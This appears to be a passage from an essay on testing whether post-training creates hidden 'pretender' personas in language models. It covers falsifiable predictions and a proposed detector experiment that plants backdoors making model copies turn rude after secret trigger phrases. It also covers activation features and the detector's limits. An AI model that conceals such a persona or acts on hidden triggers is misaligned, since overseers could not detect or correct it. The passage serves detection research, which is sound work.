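One LessWrong writer argued in 2023 that the effect shouldn't appear after a small amount of training toward a simple trait, because the base model can already produce kind or unkind responses. On this view, the effect begins only past a threshold that depends on the trait, the data and the model. This is a fair condition if supporters name the threshold in advance. They might predict that the elicitation rate of rudeness will fall over the first 10,000 training conversations and rise above its starting point by 100,000. A low rate at 100,000 would then refute the prediction. If they name the threshold only after seeing that result, they can always set it higher to explain the result away. No rival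 explanation predicts a fall followed by a rise, so that curve would also be better evidence for the effect than a simple rise.

The limit on change in Lee and colleagues' theorem suggests another fair condition. Supporters could predict that the rise will appear when developers strongly penalize the model for moving away from its original behaviour and disappear when the penalty is weak. Testers can check this by varying the penalty. If the result did not change with the penalty, that would count against this mechanism in practice, though not against the theorem.

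Proponents could also fairly restrict the hypothesis to elaborate personas, to models trained on fiction, or to prompts that judges have already rated as reading like real stories. Each restriction makes the hypothesis less important, because it then covers fewer of the chatbots people use, but the hypothesis remains testable.

Other defenses make the hypothesis untestable. A supporter might claim that the polite copy is hiding its rudeness without saying what would reveal it, or decide after a failed prediction that the prompts were poor or that the real opposite of politeness is flattery. The LessWrong writer also reasonably distinguished how much weight the opposite characters have from how good they are at being the opposite. A polite copy might be rude less often but more viciously. The tester can register a severity score in advance alongside the rate, but a supporter who turns to severity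 only after the rate has fallen is choosing the measure to suit the result.

### Could anyone find a hidden character inside the network?

A supporter of the RLHF claim may prefer to look at the model's activations, which might differ between a pretending model and a sincere one even when both give the same polite replies. Finding a direction for evil wouldn't be enough, because OLMo-3 had one long before post-training.

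Nobody knows which ordinary models contain pretenders, if any do, so the tester has to make some. Suppose the tester trains 20 copies of a model to be rude after a secret phrase, with a different phrase for each, and 20 to be sincerely polite. Another 20 are trained to answer in rhyme after their own phrases, because otherwise the detector might learn only to recognize that a model has a trigger. The tester builds the detector from the activations of half the copies, with no phrase present, and tries it on the other half. If it can't pick out the rude pretenders there, it can't be expected to find natural ones.

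Internal features with sinister-sounding labels may be a poor guide to how a model behaves. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), researchers strengthened features linked to narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, choosing some by contrast and others by meaning. Both kinds made the model describe itself as more antisocial on a questionnaire, but only those chosen by contrast made it behave worse in new scenarios. With the features chosen by meaning, behaviour differed from normal by 1.55 standard deviations, towards less antisocial conduct. The difference wasn't statistically significant despite its size, which implies only a handful of observations per group, so these features may well have had some effect. But a detector that relied on them could have raised an alarm about a model that was behaving no worse than usual.

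Internal measurements can't replace elicitation rates. In OLMo-3, how often a prompt brought out a persona didn't appear to correlate with how strongly the persona's direction could push the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could get strong pushes from early versions of the model that rarely played the persona when prompted.

Suppose the detector catches 80 per cent of the planted pretenders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sincere models. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a particular assistant contained a pretender should lower that to about 2 per cent if the detector finds nothing. But this assumes that the detector catches natural pretenders as often as planted ones. If it would catch only 20 per cent of natural pretenders, the same result lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent. The tester can't measure the catch rate for natural pretenders without a known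 example, though a detector that also catches pretenders planted by other people using other methods would deserve more trust.
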